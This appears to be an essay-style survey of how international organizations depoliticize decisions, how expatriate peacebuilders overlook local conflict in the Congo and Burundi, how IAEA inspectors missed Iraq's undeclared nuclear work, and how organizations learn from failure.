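Evidence from one district also cannot show that aid generally enlarges the state. Neveling cites Gerhard Anders, who argued that World Bank programmes in the 1990s weakened the state in Malawi.

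### Experts, neutral formats and delay

Maertens and Louis describe practices like those in Lesotho across many organizations. They interviewed staff and diplomats, and observed meetings at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. They group the practices into those that rely on expertise, on format and on time.

In 2006, ILO members were negotiating a convention on safety at work when an amendment proposed eliminating all future use of asbestos. The employers' group opposed it, with support from Canada, Switzerland and China. They argued that a ban raised complex scientific, medical and legal questions and needed expert opinion that the ILO could not provide. Workers' representatives, most governments and the ILO secretariat supported the proposal, and the members adopted it. Here, some member states used the appeal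 to expertise against the secretariat.

A neutral format can make a political recommendation look like information. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sends experts to assess environmental damage after wars, and one of its managers described these assessments to Maertens as neutral and science-based. Yet in its 2007 report on Sudan, UNEP recommended that the country "invest in environmental management to support lasting peace in Darfur", which assumes that the environment was an important issue in the conflict there. Lists of "best practices" similarly present one possible policy as the correct one.

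In the third group of practices, participants delay a decision, dilute it with further reports or turn it into routine business. For example, governments opened formal negotiations on enlarging the UN Security Council in 2009 and have since carried them over from one session to the next, turning a dispute about who should hold power into a regular agenda item.

Maertens and Louis find three broad motives for depoliticizing, although they think people often do it out of habit. One is pragmatic, since delegates who avoid a controversy can get on with what they agree on. Another is the desire of organizations for recognition and a larger role. In 2009 the head of UNHCR, António Guterres, proposed that the agency take more responsibility for victims of natural disasters. UNHCR justified this by its experience in emergencies, which made expanding its mandate look like a matter of competence.

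The remaining motive is to avoid responsibility, because nobody has to answer for a decision that supposedly followed from the data. Maertens and Louis cite a study of the IMF's rescue plan for Greece. The study argued that ignorance of the risks helped the IMF justify the plan and get around restrictions meant to hold it accountable.

The book provides better evidence of how depoliticization works than of how common it is. Maertens and Louis drew their cases from separate research projects and don't compare them systematically. They also define politics so broadly that almost anything an organization does could count as political.

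### The functionalist defence

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany argued that states could build peace by working together on practical problems. Maertens and Louis trace the defence of apolitical organizations to this idea, known as *functionalism*. As a series of premises, the argument is:

1. States that disagree about values still share practical needs, such as delivering mail and controlling disease.
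2. Experts can find ways to meet these needs without deciding whose values are right.
3. Governments will accept more from a body that stays out of their political disputes.
4. As states come to depend on this cooperation, their political conflicts become milder.
5. A neutral technical body therefore achieves more than one that brings political disagreements into the open.

The first premise is clearly true of some needs. Governments that agreed on little else have exchanged mail through the Universal Postal Union since the nineteenth century. In 1999, after the war over Kosovo had set Russia against the United States, UNEP persuaded both countries' ambassadors to authorize an assessment of the environmental damage. A member of UNEP's team attributed this to scientific competence and diplomatic skill.

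The second premise assumes that somebody has already chosen the question. In Lesotho, aid agencies asked how to improve livestock, while villagers complained mostly about South African labour practices and immigration laws. Better livestock expertise would not have addressed those complaints. The political scientist Ernst Haas, who was sympathetic to functionalism, acknowledged that making an activity uncontroversial is a political process, which usually begins in conflict.

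Measurement involves choices as well. The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, and no weight to political freedom. Data cannot prove these weights correct. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such a composite was crude. Mahbub ul Haq, the index's main designer, replied that he needed a single number that was as crude as gross national product but took more account of people's lives.

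The third premise has some support. Maertens and Louis cite research by Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks suggesting that organizations with specific, scientific tasks are less vulnerable when politicians attack them. But agreement among states is poor evidence that the people affected don't object, because governments may accept a proposal when its burdens fall on others. Jonathan's government willingly accepted the Thaba-Tseka project, whose burdens fell on farmers who had no vote at the World Bank and no longer had a meaningful one at home.

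According to the fourth premise, cooperation softens conflict. Whether it does depends on what happens when the hidden disagreement surfaces. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union because the union's rates obliged it to deliver small parcels from China very cheaply. Members had a place to argue and a strong reason to settle, so they renegotiated the rates the following year, and the United States stayed. At Thaba-Tseka, the officials mistook opposition for ignorance, so villagers who had failed to persuade them turned to sabotage.

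The conclusion therefore holds for only some tasks. Robert Cox, a political scientist who had worked at the ILO, thought functionalists had simply cast technicians as the good guys and politicians as the bad guys. That is too harsh, because openness has drawbacks. If the donors had made free elections a condition of their help, Jonathan would probably have refused it, and the mountains might have gone without a road for years. But the donors could have asked who owned the fields without mentioning the election.

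### Where a technical framing helped and where it harmed

UNHCR's lawyers have used technical points of international law to stop governments from renegotiating contested standards of refugee protection. This depoliticizes the standards, since a host government that knew all the facts might still object to the burden. It probably helps refugees whenever governments would use an open debate to weaken the rules, but it also denies poor countries that shelter many refugees a chance to argue about who should pay.

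The anthropologist Birgit Müller argues that the Food and Agriculture Organization defused the controversy over genetically modified crops by promising technical solutions, and that it encouraged campaign groups to take part while controlling how they did so. In her view, the organization ended up favouring supporters of the crops in the 1990s. Scientists are the right people to say whether a modified plant is safe to eat, but they have no special authority over who should own the seed or whether small farmers should have to depend on the companies that sell it.

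UNEP's assessment after the Kosovo war avoided this problem because Russia and the United States knew what they disagreed about and could each refuse permission. They set their dispute aside without pretending that scientists had resolved it. Lesotho's farmers could not refuse permission, and the project needed their land and daily cooperation. A technical framing is safest when the people who stand to lose from the project have accepted its aim, or can at least reopen the question later.

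Organizations can also separate the technical and political parts of a decision. In the asbestos dispute, medical evidence could show what the fibres do to the lungs, but workers, employers and governments still had to vote on the ban.

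## Expatriate habits and local knowledge in peacebuilding

The officials at Thaba-Tseka met the farmers who objected to their plans, though they attributed the objections to ignorance. Many foreigners who work for peace in war-torn countries seldom have such conversations. The political scientist Séverine Autesserre, who had worked in several conflict zones, argues that these foreigners' everyday habits separate them from the people they came to help and make their work less effective. She uses *peacebuilding* to mean anything that helps promote peace during or after a conflict, so she studies diplomats and private aid groups as well as UN staff and peacekeepers.

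### A career of short postings

In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Peaceland* (2014), Autesserre said that peacebuilding organizations value the number of countries people have worked in over the time they spend in any one of them. Suppose the UN needs someone to run a justice programme in the eastern Congo. By her account, it would usually choose someone who has run similar programmes in Kosovo and Haiti but speaks no local language over someone who has spent ten years in the province and knows its disputes but has never managed a justice programme. Colleagues suspect those who stay too long of having "gone native". Few of the expatriates she met had known much about the country before they arrived.

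Expatriate postings typically last a year or two, and less where there is active fighting. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 5* (King, Bush and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Autesserre's second book, describes how expatriates live in separate compounds and travel in white four-wheel-drive vehicles. Security rules stop many of them from walking around freely or bringing their families, so they spend their evenings with each other. One reviewer, Timothy Longman, ran a human rights office in Rwanda after the genocide and found that many of the foreigners there already knew each other from Haiti or Bosnia.

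There are good reasons for some of these habits. Armed groups do attack foreigners, and a town without clean water needs an engineer more than a historian. Autesserre accepts that professional training has made programmes more effective, but objects to how little local knowledge counts in comparison. Local people make up most of the staff but rarely become managers in their own country. A Congolese businessman told her that he had once introduced himself as Puerto Rican at a meeting abroad and had far more influence than usual.

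### From the compound to the missed conflict

Autesserre developed the argument in two books. For *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), she did fieldwork between 2001 and 2007 and interviewed more than 330 people in the Congo, France, Belgium and the United States. They included victims of violence and Congolese officers as well as foreign officials. *Peaceland* (2014) added more than a year of research in the Congo and shorter visits to Burundi, Cyprus, Israel and the Palestinian territories, South Sudan and Timor-Leste. She sat in on meetings and parties as well as reading documents. Together, the books describe this chain of causes:

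1. Organizations hire for general skills and move people on quickly, so newcomers know little about the place.
2. Compounds, security rules and a social life among foreigners keep them from learning much more.
3. They still have to act, so they rely on a simple account of the conflict that other foreigners share.
4. That account determines which problems receive money and whose warnings seem credible.
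5. Disputes that it leaves out continue, and some of them restart wider fighting.

A peace agreement in 2002 and a settlement in 2003 began a three-year transition to elections in the Congo. According to Autesserre's *Hobbes and the Congo* (2009), diplomats came to share the view that the war had ended. They began to call the country "postconflict" and to regard the remaining violence in the east as normal for the Congo. They saw national and regional politics as their proper work. Almost all the diplomats and UN managers in the country lived in Kinshasa, the mostly peaceful capital, and usually left it no more than three times a year.

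As in Bosnia, an election gave officials a clear endpoint, and specialists knew how to run one. Outsiders spent more than $500 million on the Congolese vote, although the country had almost no infrastructure and many villagers did not know what an election was for. Local peacebuilding, by contrast, had no standard method or obvious endpoint. In 2003 a newly arrived deputy head of the UN mission tried to develop a policy on local conflict. Colleagues derided the idea, and the mission dropped it when she left.

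### South Kivu in 2004

Early in 2004 there were signs of a coming crisis in South Kivu, a province on the Rwandan border. One danger was a renegade colonel, Laurent Nkunda. Because the war was officially over, the UN now classed him as an illegal actor rather than a warring party it could negotiate with, and its officials were under orders not to meet him. In May he took Bukavu, the provincial capital, and they then had to deal with him. An internal UN inquiry partly blamed staff in Kinshasa for tending to dismiss reports from the field as alarmist.

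In the same round of fighting, groups allied with President Joseph Kabila defeated the troops of a former rebel movement that Rwanda had supported. Most of the province's Congolese of Rwandan descent fled. The violence in South Kivu continued even though the two sides whose rivalry was supposed to explain it no longer faced each other there. Dozens of small militias, known as Mai Mai, fought over village land, mining sites, local government posts and the leadership of the militias themselves.

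Many Mai Mai brigade commanders could not control their own battalions, so an agreement in Kinshasa was unlikely to stop them. Yet foreign officials often treated the Mai Mai as a single force that Kabila controlled or that delegates in the capital could represent. Autesserre suggests that the UN could have posted a civilian at each of its observation sites to follow local tensions. Donors could have paid for a market or school between two hostile communities, to give them a reason to deal with each other again.

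South Kivu is good evidence that national politics did not explain all the fighting, but weaker evidence that outsiders could have ended it. When Autesserre asked UN officials in 2005 and 2008, no peacekeeping mission had a specific programme on local violence, so she had no UN success to compare with the Congo.

### How far was this the UN's own culture?

Governments overlooked much the same things. Belgium, the United States and South Africa had different interests in the Congo, and the private aid groups had different rules from the UN, but most of them accepted the same account and favoured elections. Autesserre concludes that no single organization's internal culture can explain this. She attributes only the preference for national and regional politics to the internal cultures of the UN and the embassies. The other beliefs were common among peacebuilders or in the wider world. In Barnett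 and Finnemore's table, such beliefs are external cultural causes, so only part of the failure was a pathology in the strict sense.

She also considers whether governments didn't want the UN to intervene in local disputes. The only official document she found that mentioned local conflict resolution, a 2003 report by the Secretary-General, supported it. Respect for Congolese sovereignty is not a convincing reason either, because the same diplomats closely supervised the drafting of the country's constitution. But a government need not forbid a policy in writing if officials already know the government won't fund it. Sarah Bush, another reviewer in King and colleagues, points out that donor governments answer to taxpayers and legislators at home, who have little time to follow events in distant villages.

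In 2003, shocking violence in Ituri, a district in the northeast, broke the pattern for a while. Militias killed peacekeepers, and officials feared a genocide. The UN sent more troops and mediated ceasefires, and the European Union sent its first peacekeeping force. The UN could evidently act locally when it considered a place to be at war, though Autesserre thinks it aimed only to reduce the violence to a level that foreigners considered normal.

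A simple account of a conflict can do harm even when it is partly true. By 2010 most foreigners explained the Congo's conflict through illegal mining, the rape of women and girls, and the weakness of the state. These problems were real, but the attention to rape gave armed groups a reason to use it to get noticed, as Times Higher Education's review of *Peaceland* notes. Building up the state also strengthened an army that was abusing civilians.

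### Do the habits make missions fail?

Susanna Campbell, a political scientist who also studies peacebuilders, thinks Autesserre has shown that the habits exist and create barriers, but not how much they reduce the chance of peace. Autesserre counts a project as successful if most of the people involved, including local residents, believe it promoted peace. Campbell replies that such opinions change. Evaluators have judged some projects highly unsuccessful halfway through and highly successful at the end, and others the reverse.

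Comparisons of the same programme in different places provide more direct evidence. In Duck of Minerva's *Why Do Peacebuilding Interventions Often Fail?*, Autesserre cites Anne Holohan and Adam Moore, who found that results varied widely depending on whether foreign staff socialized with their local counterparts. This supports her argument, although friendships may also form more easily in towns where a programme is already going well.

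Many peacebuilders liked Autesserre's book. She had expected hostility when she presented it to foreign ministries and aid organizations, but her audiences mostly agreed with her and assumed she was describing somebody else. Staff can therefore see that expatriates in general know too little about the places they work in, yet still believe that they themselves are exceptions.

### Burundi and the uses of bad behaviour

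Campbell's *Global Governance and Local Peace* (2018) compares country offices in Burundi as the country emerged from civil war. It covers the UN's political and peacekeeping missions, the UN Development Programme, Britain's aid ministry, the aid group CARE and a leadership training programme. Campbell followed them through six phases between 1999 and 2014, which gave her 28 observations, and drew on more than 300 interviews.

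She asked whether an office learned, meaning whether it acted to narrow the gap between its aims for peace and its results. Two conditions mattered. Headquarters had to make peacebuilding a priority, and the office had to give a varied group of local people some power to hold it to account. Rovner, Barma and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 24*, set out the four types of office that result:

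| | Local people have little say | Local people can hold the office to account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Headquarters has other priorities** | "Stagnant player": learns very little | "Micro-adaptor": makes small local adjustments |
| **Headquarters puts peacebuilding first** | "Sovereignty reinforcer": follows the host government | "Peacebuilding learner": changes its aims and methods when they don't fit |

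The UN mission achieved this combination in a project that brought Burundi's political parties together for talks from 2007 to 2009. Participants from across the political spectrum formed a group to monitor the project. The private aid groups generally found it easier to answer to local people, while UN offices had to answer to member states, including Burundi's government, which did not necessarily want its opponents to have a say. Britain's office faced the greatest barriers, partly because London wanted it to concentrate on global development targets.

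Headquarters had no procedure for giving power to outsiders, so some staff bent or bypassed the rules. In *Global Accountability and Local Peace-Building*, Campbell writes that "seemingly bad behavior is necessary for good performance." The formal rules reward offices for spending money and delivering planned programmes, much as the World Bank rewarded staff for getting loans approved. In Global Observatory's *Peacebuilding, Prevention, and Sustaining Peace* (2018), she disputes the common assumption that more accountability always improves peacebuilding, because formal accountability makes offices answer to states.

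The rule-breaking Campbell recommends differs from NASA's exceptions partly in whom it protects. The staff she admires gave the people affected more chances to object, whereas UNHCR took away refugees' best chance to refuse when it replaced individual interviews with mass registration in Bangladesh. Campbell agrees that much rule-breaking is useless or harmful, and she leaves open which kinds help.

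The reviewers had other doubts. Naazneen Barma argued that headquarters increasingly wants local flexibility, so staff who provide it are hardly breaking the rules. Dan Honig thought it almost self-evident that offices that prioritize peacebuilding work harder to improve at it. Barma also noted that the study measures learning and cannot show whether that learning made Burundi more peaceful. Campbell chose this measure because peace depends on Burundian leaders whom no foreign office controls. In 2015, the year after her study period ended, the president's decision to seek a third term set off a violent political crisis.

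### Peacekeeping usually reduces violence

Countries with peacekeepers do much better than countries without them, which suggests that expatriate habits do not ruin most missions. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the many statistical studies and found a strong link between peacekeepers and lower violence, despite the missions' well-known problems. According to a summary by the journalist Sam Ratner, scholars also agree that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians, often substantially. The UN does not choose its missions at random, so these studies may overstate the benefit if peacekeepers go to easier wars, or understate it if they go to harder ones.

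Page Fortna told Legatis (2011) in *Q&A* that peacekeeping halves the risk that a country will return to war. It does so partly by making a return to war less attractive to the fighters and by easing their fears about each other's intentions. Neither task requires much knowledge of village life. A general who sees UN troops on the road may call off an attack even if the troops can't speak the language and never talk to residents.

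A mission can be both insular and effective. Suppose that 50 of every 100 peace settlements would collapse without peacekeepers and 25 collapse with them. The missions would have prevented half the failures, and ignorance of local disputes could still have contributed to many of the remaining 25. A country can also avoid a return to national war while militias go on killing people in one province, as in the Congo during the transition. Autesserre herself says that outside support significantly improves the chances of peace. She also makes the stronger claim that neglect of local conflict "ultimately doomed" the effort in the Congo. The statistics count against applying that claim to peacekeeping in general, because missions everywhere neglected local conflict and many still helped to keep the peace.

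### Does a mixed mission do better?

In a background paper for the Challenges Forum (2020), Vincenzo Bove, Chiara Ruffa and Andrea Ruggeri report that UN missions with more nationalities among their peacekeepers saw less battlefield violence and protected civilians better. The same was true of missions whose military and civilian leaders came from different backgrounds.

Bove, Ruffa and Ruggeri (2020) found in *Composing Peace* that difference did not always help. They measured how far apart groups were in language, geography and religion. Missions generally performed better when the force commander was close to the troops in these respects, and there was less hostility and there were fewer casualties when the troops were close to the local population. This last result fits Autesserre's argument, since soldiers who share a language or religion with local people can presumably learn more from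 them. But it does not directly show the effects of living in compounds or serving short postings. A battalion from a nearby country may live in the same kind of compound as other peacekeepers, and its government may have its own interests in the war. The Secretariat also can't freely choose the best mixture of troops, because it depends on what member states offer.

### Cuts and closures in 2025 and 2026

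In October 2025, UN officials said they would cut about a quarter of the troops and police in nine peacekeeping missions, along with many civilian jobs, because member states had not paid enough. The Security Council had voted that August to end the mission in Lebanon at the close of 2026. The amount of local knowledge the UN loses depends on whose jobs are cut, which these totals don't show.

Missions recruit much of their local staff to work only in the country where the mission operates. When a mission closes, expatriates can apply for posts elsewhere, and their experience in the country will help them. But an interpreter who knows which families are fighting over a pasture usually has no other mission to go to, so the UN loses her knowledge. A mission that is shrinking rather than closing could save money by sending expatriate managers home and promoting local staff into their jobs, which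 would also bring it closer to what Autesserre recommends.

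## Nuclear inspectors who checked only declared sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited an Iraqi research centre twice a year while scientists there were secretly working towards a nuclear weapon. They missed this work because they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Diplomats in the Congo, by contrast, overlooked local conflicts partly because they rarely left the capital.

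### How inspectors checked a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. In 1971 the agency's member states settled on a model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153. Each state declares what nuclear material it has, how much, and where it is. Inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the state's records. Seals and cameras can monitor the material between visits.

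The official aim was "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of material from peaceful use, as quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly what a state needs for one bomb, either 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Pellaud, then head of the safeguards department, explained in *Safeguards in transition* that nobody can build a bomb without such material, so if inspectors know that all of it is in peaceful use, no state can be making one.

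Inspectors can only know this if the state has declared everything. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is *correct* if it matches the material at the declared places, and *complete* if the state has left nothing out. In November 1981, inspectors in Iraq found 39 fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, as the records showed. The declaration of that fuel was correct, but counting it could not reveal whether Iraq had more uranium in a building that no inspector had entered.

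### What Iraq hid

Iraq declared a few facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. They took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

Israel did not trust the inspections and bombed the Tamuz-1 reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. Hans Gruemm, then the head of safeguards, defended his department's work in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He went through the ways Iraq could have taken fuel from the reactor or secretly made plutonium in it, and argued that inspectors would have noticed. He may well have been right about the reactor. But he also dismissed worries about facilities not yet under safeguards, reasoning that they would be useless without plutonium, which only Tamuz-1 could produce. Iraq went on to pursue enriched uranium, which it could make without a reactor.

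On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards in Iraq, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The announcement covered only material that Iraq had declared.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its whole nuclear programme and authorized the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected site. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha of equipment. It also noticed a puzzlingly large electricity supply at Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

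Iraqi guards kept the second team out of a military camp where the equipment was hidden. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September, inspectors seized papers describing work on a bomb.

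The first team had broad legal powers and expected to find a secret programme, but could not prove one existed until governments supplied intelligence. Inspectors in the 1980s probably could not have proved it through curiosity alone either, although the evidence would have been fresher.

### The case for culture

In his book *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2022), Trevor Findlay of the University of Melbourne considers political and organizational explanations for the failure before turning to culture. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) summarizes the cultural argument that staff assumed no state would deliberately cheat, least of all by building a second set of facilities alongside its declared ones. Staff also thought that inspectors must not go on a "witch hunt" for undeclared material.

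Findlay thinks engineers found it "professionally satisfying and culturally more comfortable" to deal with material they could measure than to speculate about what a state might be hiding. As at the IMF, professional training helped shape what staff saw as proper work. Recruitment did little to correct this preference, because member states essentially nominated the inspectors and nobody chose them for investigative skill. In the early years, inspectors received little training, and headquarters filed their reports carelessly.

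Deference to governments was also part of the culture. Some staff suspected that if they caught a state cheating, member states or their own leaders would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it. Those staff therefore had little reason to look for cheating.

The inspectors' record was also reassuring, because they had found no major violation before Iraq. But they had not been looking for hidden plants, so their record was no evidence that none existed.

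The safeguards department was also divided. Peter Tempus, who ran it from 1983 to 1987, said in a panel discussion printed in the IAEA Bulletin (1994) that he had inherited "a federation of safeguards divisions". This may have made it harder to assemble a picture of a whole country. But Tempus did not suggest that one division had known something about Iraq that another needed, so his remark is weak evidence about that case.

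The culture extended beyond the secretariat. Roger Howsley, who then worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once told his boss that he didn't understand why inspectors verified only declared material, since nobody would divert that. His boss tapped him on the head and said he would eventually understand. Findlay says governments and the nuclear industry helped create the safeguards culture. Under Barnett and Finnemore's definition, only the secretariat's part in that culture could make the failure a pathology.

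### The case for the rules

The rival explanation is that member states wrote rules too narrow for inspectors to find anything hidden. Rudolf Rometsch, who headed safeguards from 1969 to 1978, told the same panel that the committee drafting the model agreement in 1970 had discussed whether inspectors should search for undeclared facilities and concluded that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". The agency designed its inspections accordingly.

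David Fischer, a former assistant director general, described the limits in the IAEA Bulletin (1997). An earlier system had let inspectors go anywhere inside a nuclear plant, which the industrial countries that now had to accept inspections found too flexible. The new agreement was meant to confine routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. It also reduced the maximum number of visits and listed the inspectors' tasks in detail. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes clauses that required the agency to avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear work.

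States also resisted later attempts to widen the inspectors' task. Gruemm recalled on the panel that in 1979 his department tried to discuss how to verify that declarations were complete, but various states objected. He got the term "undeclared facility" into the agency's 1980 glossary only by bypassing them. Yet in his article on Tamuz the next year, he wrote that it was "not the task of the Inspectorate to speculate about the intentions of States". His public caution therefore doesn't reliably show what he thought inspectors should do.

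The agreement was broader than the practice, covering *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. Findlay recounts in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) that South Africa proposed restricting safeguards to declared material during the negotiations. The other states defeated the proposal because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration. This is compatible with Rometsch's account, since states refused to exempt hidden material from safeguards but did not want inspectors routinely searching for it. According to Fischer, the drafters thought that national intelligence services would discover any secret plant, and that the IAEA would then ask for a special inspection.

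### Special inspections as a test

On paper, the IAEA could request special inspections from the start. If a state's explanations and routine inspections did not provide enough information to judge compliance, the agency could ask for more access, including to undeclared sites. The state had to agree, but the Board of Governors, made up of member states, could press it if it refused.

Staff had this power but hardly ever invoked it. Narrow rules alone would explain this only if staff had lacked the power or been refused when they tried to use it. Laura Rockwood, later a senior legal adviser at the agency, joined in 1985 and was surprised to find that even people in its legal office thought special inspections could not be used to clarify suspected undeclared activities. In 1992 the Board confirmed that they could, and no state had to sign a new agreement first. The strict version of the legal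 explanation is therefore wrong, because staff had come to believe in a prohibition that the agreement did not contain.

However, staff also avoided special inspections because they reasonably expected states to object. North Korea refused the agency's request for one in 1993. The Board backed the agency, and North Korea left the IAEA the next year.

In Iraq's case, the agency also needed grounds for a request. Inspectors could not officially use press reports or intelligence in their assessments, and governments were reluctant to share intelligence that might expose their sources. The media had reported that Iraq was smuggling nuclear goods, and Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions. A suspicious inspector would have had to challenge the ban on outside information before doing much with the reports or the statements.

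The failure probably began with governments and then became part of the staff's culture. Around 1970, states made it clear that they did not want a search for hidden plants. Staff designed a system to suit those states, and newcomers who knew nothing of the negotiations assumed its limits were legal requirements. Findlay calls this "cultural amnesia". Richard Hooper, who later led the agency's main reform programme, spent a couple of weeks with Fischer trying to find out why everyone had concentrated on declared material, and concluded that "there is no answer, it just is that way."

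This makes the IAEA a fairly good example of a pathology, but a less damaging one than it first appears. Its staff could have asked for special inspections but did not, much as UN headquarters never asked the Security Council for a stronger mandate in Rwanda. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have agreed to a special inspection, or whether inspectors would have found the right building.

### The reforms

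In September 1991 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told the Board that inspectors needed more information, access to any relevant place, and strong support from the Security Council. In 1993 the secretariat began *Programme 93+2*, a two-year effort to plan a better system. According to Wedekind and Larrimore, in *IAEA symposium on international safeguards*, the programme aimed to detect undeclared activities and make ordinary inspections cheaper. One promising method was environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of nuclear work in dust, water or soil.

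Some of the new measures fell within the agency's existing powers. Others needed states' consent, so in 1997 the Board approved the *Additional Protocol*, an optional extra agreement. States that accept it must report on every stage of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. The agency also began to assess each state as a whole, asking how it might obtain material for a bomb and what signs that would leave.

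| | Before 1991 | After the reforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Main question** | Is the declaration correct? | Is it correct and complete? |
| **Information** | Declarations and inspections | Also satellite images, environmental samples, open sources and intelligence |
| **Routine access** | Agreed points in declared facilities | Wider, where the state has accepted the Additional Protocol |
| **What staff assess** | Each facility | The state as a whole |

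An IAEA article argues that with the protocol's powers, inspectors would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The claim suits the agency because it puts the blame on missing legal authority, but it is plausible for buildings so close to those inspectors already visited. It is less convincing for remote sites such as Tarmiya, where inspectors would first have needed a reason to look.

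### How far the culture changed

Old habits did not disappear in 1991. That year South Africa joined the treaty and declared a stock of 90 percent enriched uranium. Fischer heard at a seminar in 1997 that the size of the stock "raised eyebrows" in the secretariat but apparently led to no action. It was a clue that South Africa had once built nuclear weapons, which the country revealed in March 1993. South Africa had broken no rule, because it had dismantled the weapons before joining.

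Pellaud told the 1994 panel that the old system was a cathedral, to which the agency might add "a few little churches or chapels" for undeclared facilities. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, wanted the agency to integrate the old and new methods rather than just add the new ones. Inspectors can measure a fuel rod to an agreed precision, but they have to use their own judgement about whether a country's imports look suspicious, and the country may call that judgement biased.

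According to VCDNP's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, Findlay said at a launch event for his book that the culture had "moved on" from the Iraq case. He points to better training and debriefing of inspectors, closer cooperation between inspectors and analysts, and open acknowledgement that completeness matters. But these are mostly procedures and official values, and he wrote in his 2021 paper that the staff's underlying assumptions were "simply unknown" and that only a thorough survey could reveal them. He also found some staff defensive about the subject. *Reflections on Safeguards Culture* notes that the agency promotes a "safety culture" and a "security culture" in national nuclear programmes but has no equivalent term for its own inspectors.

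### Iran since 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities since. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes. Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever seen, and in November 2026 the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr plant.

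The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, as of 13 June 2025. That could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors therefore cannot even check whether Iran's declarations are correct, which was the part of the job they were good at before 1991.

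Governments disagree about who is responsible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran had already called normal inspections "materially impracticable" while it was under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

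The agency's persistence is only weak evidence for Findlay's view that the culture has changed, because inspectors of the 1980s would also have protested if they had lost track of declared uranium. More inquisitive staff can ask better questions and report openly what they don't know, but they cannot inspect a site if the state refuses them access. Inspectors could search Iraq in 1991 because it had just lost a war and the Security Council was threatening it with tougher sanctions. In 2026 the Council can put similar pressure on Iran only if no permanent member vetoes it, and one of those members, the United States, helped bomb the sites.

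## Whether international organizations learn from failure

After Iraq's deception came to light, nuclear inspectors began to ask whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. They had changed their beliefs about how states cheat, which they would not have needed to do just to improve their seals and cameras. In *When Knowledge Is Power*, Haas (1991) calls a change of belief *learning* and a change of methods alone *adaptation*. The UN is a good place to look for the difference because it has published several inquiries into its own worst failures.

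### Adaptation and learning

In Haas's terms, an organization adapts when it adds or drops activities without examining the theory behind them. It learns when its people question that theory, and perhaps the organization's purpose, and redesign the programme around new knowledge that experts agree on.

He saw the start of UN peacekeeping as adaptation. In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld organized the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. The UN took on a new task but kept making decisions about security much as before.

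Haas's example of learning is the World Bank. In 1945 the Bank's problem was how to rebuild Europe, by 1955 how to speed up industrial growth in poorer countries, and by 1975 how to end poverty. Only adding each task to the last would have been adaptation. Haas thought the Bank had come to learn, because its staff used theories of development to explain how roads and dams led to growth, and how growth would reduce poverty.

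The vaccine agency whose register burned would be adapting if it kept a second copy in another town, and learning if its staff concluded that they could vaccinate children safely without a register.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön had drawn a similar distinction in the 1970s, in their work on companies and public agencies. They used the term *single-loop* learning for correcting an error without changing the target, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 20°C. In *double-loop* learning, people also question the target, for example by asking whether 20°C is the right temperature. Haas's standard is stricter because he also requires new knowledge that experts accept.

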